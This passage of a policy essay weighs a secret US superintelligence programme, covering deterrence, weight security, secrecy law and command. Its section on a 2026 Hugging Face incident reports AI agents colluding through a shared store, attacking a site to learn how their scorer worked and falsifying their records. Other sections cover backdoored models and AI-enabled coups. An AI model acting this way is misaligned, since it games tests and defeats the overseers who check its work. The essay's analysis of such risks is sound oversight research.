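- China might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then there is no Chinese race to win.
- The United States might hide how close it is. They think this is unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and the researchers themselves.
- China might expect to win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

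Even if nobody is racing yet, an advocate can reasonably reply that Washington might want to finish before China realises what is at stake. But a programme of this size could be what alerts China. The problem with a close race is harder to answer. The long lead that Aschenbrenner wants would also convince China that it was going to lose, and an attack would make most sense during the months set aside for checking alignment.

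Stopping Chinese spies has a similar drawback. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up by stealing if its espionage succeeds, and may turn to force if it fails. This is probably too stark, since a China that stole some secrets might be only a little behind, which would be uncomfortable but no reason for war. But Aschenbrenner hopes the state would stop the theft, so he has to explain what Beijing would do then.

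Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which two countries hold back if they trust each other. They score mutual restraint as worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. On these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. But that inference depends heavily on the score of 10 for mutual restraint. If the score were only 3, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

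They also give an example in which Washington would rationally race. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building is better. But the example leaves out the war they warn about. If building also brings a 15 percent chance of an equally bad war before the system is finished, the total risk from building rises to about 24 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice even without an agreement.

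*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear alone would restrain anyone. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the upfront cost. If *π* is 0.9 and *I* is 1, the prize must exceed about 12 when *D* is 100, and about 112 when *D* is 1,000. So more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, *D* drops out of the calculation. A country that waits faces the same catastrophe anyway, because its rival builds the system. Fear of an AI disaster can restrain a country only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely, for example because the rival also holds back.

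### Whether the threat would work

Some critics of MAIM accept that superintelligence would frighten governments but doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Radar and satellites can detect incoming missiles, and a government can be confident that some of its own missiles will survive to hit back. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly invisible, a victim may not know who sabotaged it, and the sabotage may fail.

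In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what governments can see of a rival's AI progress. A government that counts chips and data centres learns little about better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than they expected. Washington could also see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was building superintelligence. Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike and so tries to strike first. Spying is supposed to reassure both sides, but it could make things worse because an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its work.

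Merging the American companies would leave Beijing with one organisation to watch instead of at least a dozen. But Beijing would also lose the released models that now show outsiders roughly how good American AI is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, which includes talks and inspections meant to reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't defend a secret programme, which would increase that uncertainty.

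The critics also think that the red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage, are too vague. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop work on superintelligence, points out that a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen without any single day being an obvious moment for Beijing to object. The essay also argues that waiting for full automation leaves almost no time to respond, and proposes earlier limits on advanced chip factories or on the concentration of chips in data centres. These would be easier to monitor, but American companies have probably already built data centres that would break them.

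Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But slowly automating research, unlike a blackout, is not a single event that everyone would notice. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to interfere. If it took weeks, MAIM would probably fail, and the leader might finish before anyone could react. A government that feared this would have a reason to attack early.

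Sabotage might also only slow a project down. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably broke about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer who discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects carry on more slowly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats as an open question whether a country could keep sabotaging a rival.

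The threat of sabotage may not deter a rival even if sabotage would halt its project. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a government loses its programme whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

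A single act of sabotage that delayed the American programme by eight months would cancel the whole gain from merging the companies. China could cause such a delay without destroying anything permanently.

Wildeford and Delaney come closest to defending the programme against the threat. They observe that the United States could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. A 2018 American nuclear policy document already suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might draw a nuclear response. In the example, if the promise of retaliation raises the penalty for a missile strike from 50 to 70, Beijing no longer gains from missiles in the third row, but it still gains 15.5 from a cyberattack, whose source might never become clear. So the promise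 would mostly push an attacker towards covert methods.

### Changing the rival's calculation

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have since looked for ways to make an attack less attractive without threatening sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its whole AI industry more resilient, and compares this to the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. If the country could absorb an attack and carry on, an attacker would gain little. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the data centres to stay vulnerable, so the two strategies conflict. Resilience is also hard to reconcile with a single merged programme, which would be easier to knock out than several companies with separate staff and data centres.

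Washington could also try to reduce the loss Beijing expects from an American victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that rivals might not start a preventive war if they were surer that a United States with overwhelming AI would not trample them. In the example, if American promises cut the expected loss from 100 to 25, neither attack is worthwhile even at an 85 percent chance of American success. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines such assurances with mutual restraint and resilience.

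It would be hard to get anyone to believe the promises. Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. A secret military programme would make such a promise even less credible, particularly if its supporters had already persuaded Congress that it would bring dominance over China.

### Data centres under fire

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney described firing missiles at data centres as beyond the pale. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since attacked data centres, mainly with drones. Mint's *Decoded* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon still could not restore data held only at two of the sites. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, hitting three supercomputers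 with Nvidia chips that Russia will struggle to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that attacks on Russia's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt campus at Kaluga, knocked parts of it offline. The site Berg and Ho imagined would use more than 100 times as much power as Kaluga.

Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls these attacks a new front in war. They are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage, but because all of them took place during armed conflicts, they are weak evidence that China would attack one in peacetime. Backups can greatly reduce the harm. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in September, only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in three other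 countries, according to Interfax-Ukraine. An AI developer can back up its weights just as easily, but it could not quickly replace a hundred thousand advanced chips.

Advocates of the programme can point out that company data centres are just as exposed. Private ownership did not protect Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. If an American company came close to superintelligence by itself, Beijing would have much the same reason to stop it, and might not believe that the US government was uninvolved. Companies can put screens around generators and nets over cooling equipment, but aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, Interfax-Ukraine reports.

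This is a strong argument for state defence, but it does not require the state to own the data centres or merge the companies, because an air-defence battery can protect a private building as well as a federal one. A government programme would have one real advantage: Beijing might expect harsher retaliation for attacking it. Washington has usually answered Chinese hacking of American companies with indictments and sanctions. But it could announce that it would treat an attack on any frontier company's data centres as an attack on the United States.

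## What secrecy protects and what it hides

Air defences can protect a data centre from missiles but not from theft of the model inside it. Aschenbrenner relies on the danger of theft more than any other when he argues for the programme. A government could keep three different things secret: the model weights, the research methods that produced them, and the existence and state of the project, including how capable its systems are and whether any have misbehaved. Each can be secret without the others. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking but kept the weights secret.

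### What a rival would gain

A state that stole the weights of a leading model would save the billions of dollars that training costs, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. If it stole Astra's weights, it could also use the hacking ability that OpenAI withholds from the public.

How much stealing an American model would help China in a race depends on how far behind China is and how many chips it has. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, though Epoch AI's partial catalogue suggested about five times as much. On Rodriguez's figures, a single theft would let China catch up for a while. But China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model, which matters if the copies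 are doing AI research, and it would fall behind again when the Americans trained a better one. A spy with lasting access would help China far more, because he could steal each new model as it appeared.

Stolen methods keep their value for longer. If China learned a training technique that halved the compute needed to reach a given capability, it could use the technique in every later model. For a country short of chips, this would be like owning twice as many. However, methods are hard to keep secret for long, because researchers take them to new jobs.

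News about the state of a project helps a rival build its own much less than technical details would. It could still frighten Beijing into speeding up or attacking, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But outsiders need this information to judge whether the project is safe, and if the project is secret, a foreign intelligence service is more likely to get it than an American scientist is.

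China can also copy a lot without breaking into anything. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Better security for the weights cannot prevent this while the model is on sale. The programme could prevent it by not selling access to its models, but it would then lose the customers who now pay for most of the research.

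### How well the companies guard their weights

In 2024 researchers at RAND set out five levels of protection for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of the best state hacking agencies. Level 5 should stop an operation that such an agency treats as a top priority, with perhaps a thousand experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

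RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* as a reason the private sector may be unable to keep powerful AI secure by itself. A company usually cannot find out that a foreign agency has tampered with its suppliers' equipment or recruited one of its engineers unless someone with access to secret intelligence tells it. American law also forbids most private employers from giving their staff lie-detector tests.

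The best recent evidence suggests that the companies are well short of level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But in the replies reported by ProtoThema, neither company disputes the rating. Anthropic said stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and co-operation between government and industry, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including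 AI tools.

The evidence of actual thefts is much thinner. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but he does not cite a particular theft, and no company or government seems to have publicly confirmed one. This is only weakly reassuring, because a theft of weights is so easy to miss.

The best-documented case of theft involves research rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets about AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. He had pasted the contents of internal files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google took about a year and a half to catch him.

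Aschenbrenner is probably right that China could steal a leading model if it tried hard enough, but it is less certain that the US government would protect one better than a company would. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock up computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Like model weights, the tools were dangerous files that anyone could copy, and the NSA lost control of them despite having expertise and legal powers that AI companies lack.

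Government agencies could still greatly improve security at several companies at once by sharing intelligence about foreign hackers, vetting key staff and testing equipment. Wiblin thinks that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and that members of both parties would support this. A merged project would have fewer buildings and networks to defend, but one successful spy there might get everything.

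China is starting to protect its models without merging or hiding its companies. Its commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft might also restrict "world-leading" language models, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba, which used to publish its models' weights, has withheld those of its latest flagship model.

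### Klaus Fuchs and compartments

The Manhattan Project had almost everything Aschenbrenner wants for AI, including military security officers, isolated sites and censored mail. Klaus Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on the British bomb project. British officials vouched for him, and Manhattan Project officers accepted their word. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which sets off plutonium by squeezing it with explosives. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier written descriptions of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the bomb in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had traced him through old Soviet telegrams.

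Groves had divided the work into compartments to limit the damage any one spy could do. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax these restrictions inside Los Alamos, where scientists with the right badge could discuss each other's problems and attend a weekly talk. This helped them design the bomb, but it also helped Fuchs spy. Stricter compartments would still not have kept implosion from him, because he was assigned to work on it.

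The Army's security rules also made the work less safe. Some workers at the Oak Ridge plants did not know that too much uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, and visitors from Los Alamos found them storing it in dangerous quantities. When Richard Feynman, a young physicist, went to explain the danger, the Army had to let him tell the engineers things the rules had kept from them.

A spy like Fuchs would be a bigger threat to an AI project's methods than to its weights. He could explain a training technique in a few pages or from memory, but he could not memorise a trillion numbers. If the weights fill a terabyte and the network caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second, sending them would take more than 11 days of continuous transmission, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They work without classifying any research or hiding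 the project, though they would not stop somebody who could switch them off.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but the Soviets still needed four years to build a bomb. Stolen model weights would be useful much sooner, so guarding them matters even more than guarding bomb designs did.

### What American secrecy law covers

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, contains the strongest secrecy rule in American law. It restricts all data about designing and making nuclear weapons, producing bomb material, and using that material to generate energy, except data the government has released. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone comes up with it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government funding.

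The definition of restricted data does not include AI research. If a model produced a working bomb design, the design would probably be restricted data, and an ambitious official might argue that the model's weights were too. Restricting a technique for training chatbots would stretch the definition much further. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but it would struggle to define dangerous AI research as narrowly as the design of a nuclear weapon.

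The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together largely from public sources. A judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

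The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions in many fields, but only when someone applies for a patent. Agencies from the Defense Department to NASA can then order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Officials must review each order after a year, according to *Why Is the United States Government Hiding These Inventions?* (2026). In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret, but withdrew the order within weeks after he and his university protested. An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for patents, which many prefer anyway because a patent discloses the method to competitors.

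Neither law would let officials classify a private company's research in general, but they could classify it without either law if the company joined the programme. The main presidential order on classification, issued in 2009, covers information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it, which would include research under a programme contract. Staff would sign lifelong secrecy agreements and could go to prison for telling a journalist about classified work.

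The US executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but officials judge for themselves whether they are doing so. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

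Officials can also withhold information without classifying any research. Trump's order of June 2026 required the administration to finish a framework for testing frontier models by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Companies are supposed to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

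The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide yet and that the framework's real purpose is to give it a head start on new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide what the tests find about a particular software flaw, but a poor reason to hide which models officials test. Officials should also hide the test questions, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass.

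### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the people running an AGI project will hide it by default, whether or not the military is involved. He guesses that companies already wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. They would have stronger reasons to wait with AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and perhaps being shut down. He expects them to tell the White House, partly because a president who already knows about the project will see a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who learns of it from the whistleblower might shut it down.

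In a secret programme, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest systems were aligned. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and every outside expert consulted would be another possible leak. The executives and officials would also be judging their own decisions, and would have strong reasons to believe that they had not risked everyone's lives.

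The danger is greatest if a fault in the system leads it to hide that fault. People can find and repair ordinary bugs, but a system more capable than its overseers, with access to everything they use, might stop them from repairing this one. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that its makers believe is aligned. His rough probabilities for different kinds of failure are not much use, because they add up to 95 percent and two of the labels do not match his list.

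He thinks openness could multiply the brainpower devoted to the problem by 10 to 1,000. To see why this might matter, suppose each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a hidden fault. Thirty reviewers would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, chance of finding it, and 300 would have about a 95 percent chance. Real reviewers are not independent, and if no existing test can detect the fault, 300 people running the same tests will all miss it. But colleagues who share a building, a boss and a theory probably miss the same things more often than strangers do.

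Two discoveries about encryption in late November and early December 2026 show what outside reviewers add. Anthropic published a method, found by unreleased Claude models, for attacking the mathematics behind two new security standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers examined the method and pointed out that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The same week, the NSA warned that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses and urged an immediate move to stronger encryption. An official said that this was a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agency was probably right to keep the method secret and publish the warning, since people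 can start upgrading without knowing the details. But nobody outside the government and the companies can check the claim, so outsiders cannot tell how worried to be.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

Kokotajlo compares the judgments an AGI project would have to make with one that the Manhattan Project made. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that it would not. The fullest written version of the argument, finished in 1946, a year after the first test, found that the heated air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. It still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

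The Los Alamos physicists worked in complete secrecy and correctly concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so an advocate of a secret AGI programme could cite the episode. But the question suited a small secret group. The physicists understood the laws of heat and radiation well, a competent colleague could check the calculation in a few days, and they didn't have to worry about being misled by the thing they were studying, as AI researchers might. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a large AI model will acquire in training.

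Secret American calculations about nuclear explosions also went badly wrong in March 1954, when a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, called Castle Bravo, released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the world learned how serious the fallout was largely because the boat's crew came home sick.

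To reduce secrecy, Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores after passing certain milestones, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use their internal models under close monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, and let employees criticise it in public. The models' weights would stay secret. He used to oppose this much openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks that even with secrecy, rivals will race as hard as they can and China will find out what is happening.

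The claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can is the weakest part of his argument. Beijing does not seem to be racing to AGI now, and an American announcement that AI had taken over AI research could change that. Monitored access for 10,000 people would also give Chinese companies more chances to distil the models. Publishing the safety case is easier to defend, since an argument that a system is safe would do little to help a rival build one.

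### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026, in its *Security incident disclosure*, that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI made its own statement on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

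OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at its offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a hacking test, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Most of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

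The agents had worked out the secret codes that counted as success in the test, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject codes they had obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI does not seem to have used the transcript check they expected.

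The inquiry had serious limits, most of which METR lists. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says it disclosed every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the sort of access that federal crash investigators get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the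 training that caused it, which could take weeks or months.

The public learned a great deal from even this limited inquiry, and criticism improved it. The investigators had two days at first. After they questioned OpenAI's data and noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice. Classification would have affected each of these steps differently.

| What happened in 2026 | If the agents had belonged to a classified programme |
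|---|---|
| Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it | Still possible, though officials might have asked the company to keep quiet |
| OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own | Only if officials declassified the programme's role |
| Three outside researchers examined the transcripts | Only researchers with clearances whom the government had chosen |
| They published their findings, with some redactions | Officials could have withheld the whole report |
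| Outsiders criticised the inquiry and its limits | Impossible unless officials released the report |

If the laboratory had been classified, the public might have learned that an AI had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose it was or how the agents had organised themselves. An advocate of secrecy can answer that a classified laboratory would have kept its agents off the internet, so Hugging Face would have been safe. This is probably true, although isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges. But the agents could still have organised themselves and falsified their records inside the laboratory, with no outside victim to raise the alarm as Hugging Face did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

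Clearances also don't protect against AI systems that behave like spies. Security officers can look into an engineer's debts and relatives abroad, but such checks don't work on AI agents like the ones that broke into OpenAI's own systems.

### Whether cleared inspectors could do the work

Advocates of the programme can fairly reply that the companies are already secretive. OpenAI decided what METR could see, and one of the models behind the attack was an internal model the public had never used. Wiblin complains that OpenAI still has not fully explained how a swarm of agents took over one of its research clusters, and he wants Congress to ask the companies whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. A programme with strong inspectors might even be safer than secretive companies.

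Hastings-Woodhouse describes what such a programme could look like, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the dispute. Before each major step, the developers would have to convince a civilian board of technical experts that it was safe, and approval would need more than a simple majority.

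The US Navy's nuclear reactors are the best precedent for running a secret programme safely. Their designs are secret, but experts from the civilian nuclear regulator review new ones, and the Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 70 years of operation. Collier argues that the reporting rules that grew out of the stealth bomber programme also show that the government can oversee secret work (*What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, 2026). But the managers of the Navy's A-12, a secret stealth attack plane of the same period, kept giving optimistic reports while it fell behind schedule and went over budget. The defense secretary cancelled it in 1991 after an inquiry found that they had played down the problems.

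Inspectors of naval reactors also have advantages that inspectors of AGI would lack. Engineers agree on how a reactor can fail, and inspectors can rely on measurements of its temperature and radiation, whereas an AI system might deceive them. Researchers are still inventing methods for judging AI systems, so it matters more that many different people examine them. A programme could clear a few hundred researchers, which would be far better than a few dozen, but some of the best would be foreigners or unwilling to sign a secrecy agreement. Those who were cleared would depend on the government for their clearances and could not take a disagreement to the public.

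Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that, in such a disagreement, the president could order a halt at any time, but only the board could resume training. Congress would have to give the board that authority by law, and a president who believed that China was a few months behind would have to accept the board's refusal to resume.

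## Who would command the programme

A board that could refuse the president would be rare in American government. Whether AGI needs one depends partly on whether a private company or the government seems more dangerous. Aschenbrenner worries about a company's chief executive having the power of a state, while many of his critics worry about a government with an obedient AI workforce and nobody outside it who could stop it.

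### A chief executive or a president

Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence more than he trusts a company, because the Constitution, the courts and military officers already restrain the government. His argument assumes only that more people can stop officials than can stop executives, not that officials are wiser.

But Aschenbrenner is comparing a future company with today's government. If AI can replace a company's engineers, it can probably replace soldiers, intelligence analysts and prosecutors too, and the president would need other people's cooperation as little as the chief executive would. The state can also arrest a chief executive, a power no company has over a president. Aschenbrenner could answer that the state would be unable to arrest the head of a company that had superintelligence, but that is a good reason to put inspectors in the companies before they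 build it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), is the fullest account of how AI could help a few people seize a country. It treats company heads and generals, as well as presidents, as possible plotters.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse him. A head of state could begin by openly replacing many of them with AI systems that obey him personally, and present this obedience as ordinary respect for the chain of command. Once the systems controlled enough weapons, he could order them to take over. Strikes would then achieve little, because AI would be doing the work, and he could discard even his allies. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so he would not need to automate the whole army.

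Somebody who controls training could instead build in a secret loyalty. A compromised model would pass the loyalty on when it helped to train its successor. Years later the armed forces might test one of its descendants, find nothing wrong and deploy it. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that anyone could pass a loyalty down through generations of models.

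The head of a leading project might not need other institutions to adopt his AI. If AI had automated research there, he could use much of the project's compute for hacking, planning and weapons design while nobody else had anything comparable. An accelerating race can open a huge gap between rivals, and a similar gap could open between a project and its own government.

Having several separate developers makes a coup harder, because a plotter at one would have to contend with capable AI at the others, and outsiders can test each company's models for hidden loyalties. Merging the developers would leave fewer people in a position to attempt a coup, and officials could watch those few more closely. Forethought still advises governments not to centralise development unless it is needed to reduce some other risk, and to build protections against coups into any project they do centralise.

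The military versions of these scenarios require much better AI than today's and armed forces willing to trust it with weapons, which would probably take years. Civilian offices could change sooner, because software that searches messages or drafts prosecutions does not need robots.

### The president and the bomb

The closest existing model for commanding a decisive weapon is the American nuclear arsenal, where the president alone decides. That arrangement began after the Manhattan Project had built the bomb, as a restraint on the generals. An order of 25 July 1945, which Groves drafted, directed the Air Forces to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. On 10 August, after Nagasaki, Truman learned that another bomb would be ready within about a week, and ordered that nobody use it without his express authority.

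Today a military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase of nuclear war plans. The president may consult his advisers before ordering a strike but does not need their agreement, and neither Congress nor the defense secretary has a veto. He reads out a code that proves his identity, and the military sends the order to the crews. Two officers in each missile control centre must act together, and a launch normally requires crews in two centres.

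Officers may refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and look for lawful options. But launch crews check only that an order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

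Sole presidential authority suits nuclear weapons because presidents almost never use them and everyone would notice if they did. An AGI would carry out huge numbers of instructions every day, most of them invisible to outsiders. Sole authority over the bomb has also been compatible with democracy partly because a president can't use it to read his opponents' messages or win an election, whereas an obedient AI workforce would be extremely useful in domestic politics.

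### What Congress would hear

Congress paid for the atomic bomb mostly without knowing it. The Army hid the money among other items in its budget. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about the plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Stimson and others told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, when they needed more money. Truman spent nearly three months as vice president without learning about it. Stimson mentioned a new explosive to him on the day Roosevelt died, 12 April 1945, and Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on 25 April.

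The modern rules are stricter, but they still allow the most sensitive programmes to be disclosed to very few members of Congress. A president must normally report covert operations to the two intelligence committees. In extraordinary cases he may tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. The defence secretary must report to Congress every year on the Pentagon's secret programmes, but he can withhold details of the most sensitive ones from everyone except the senior members of the defence committees.

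In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a secret briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications. He could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005. A member of Congress briefed in the same way on whether an AI was aligned would understand even less.

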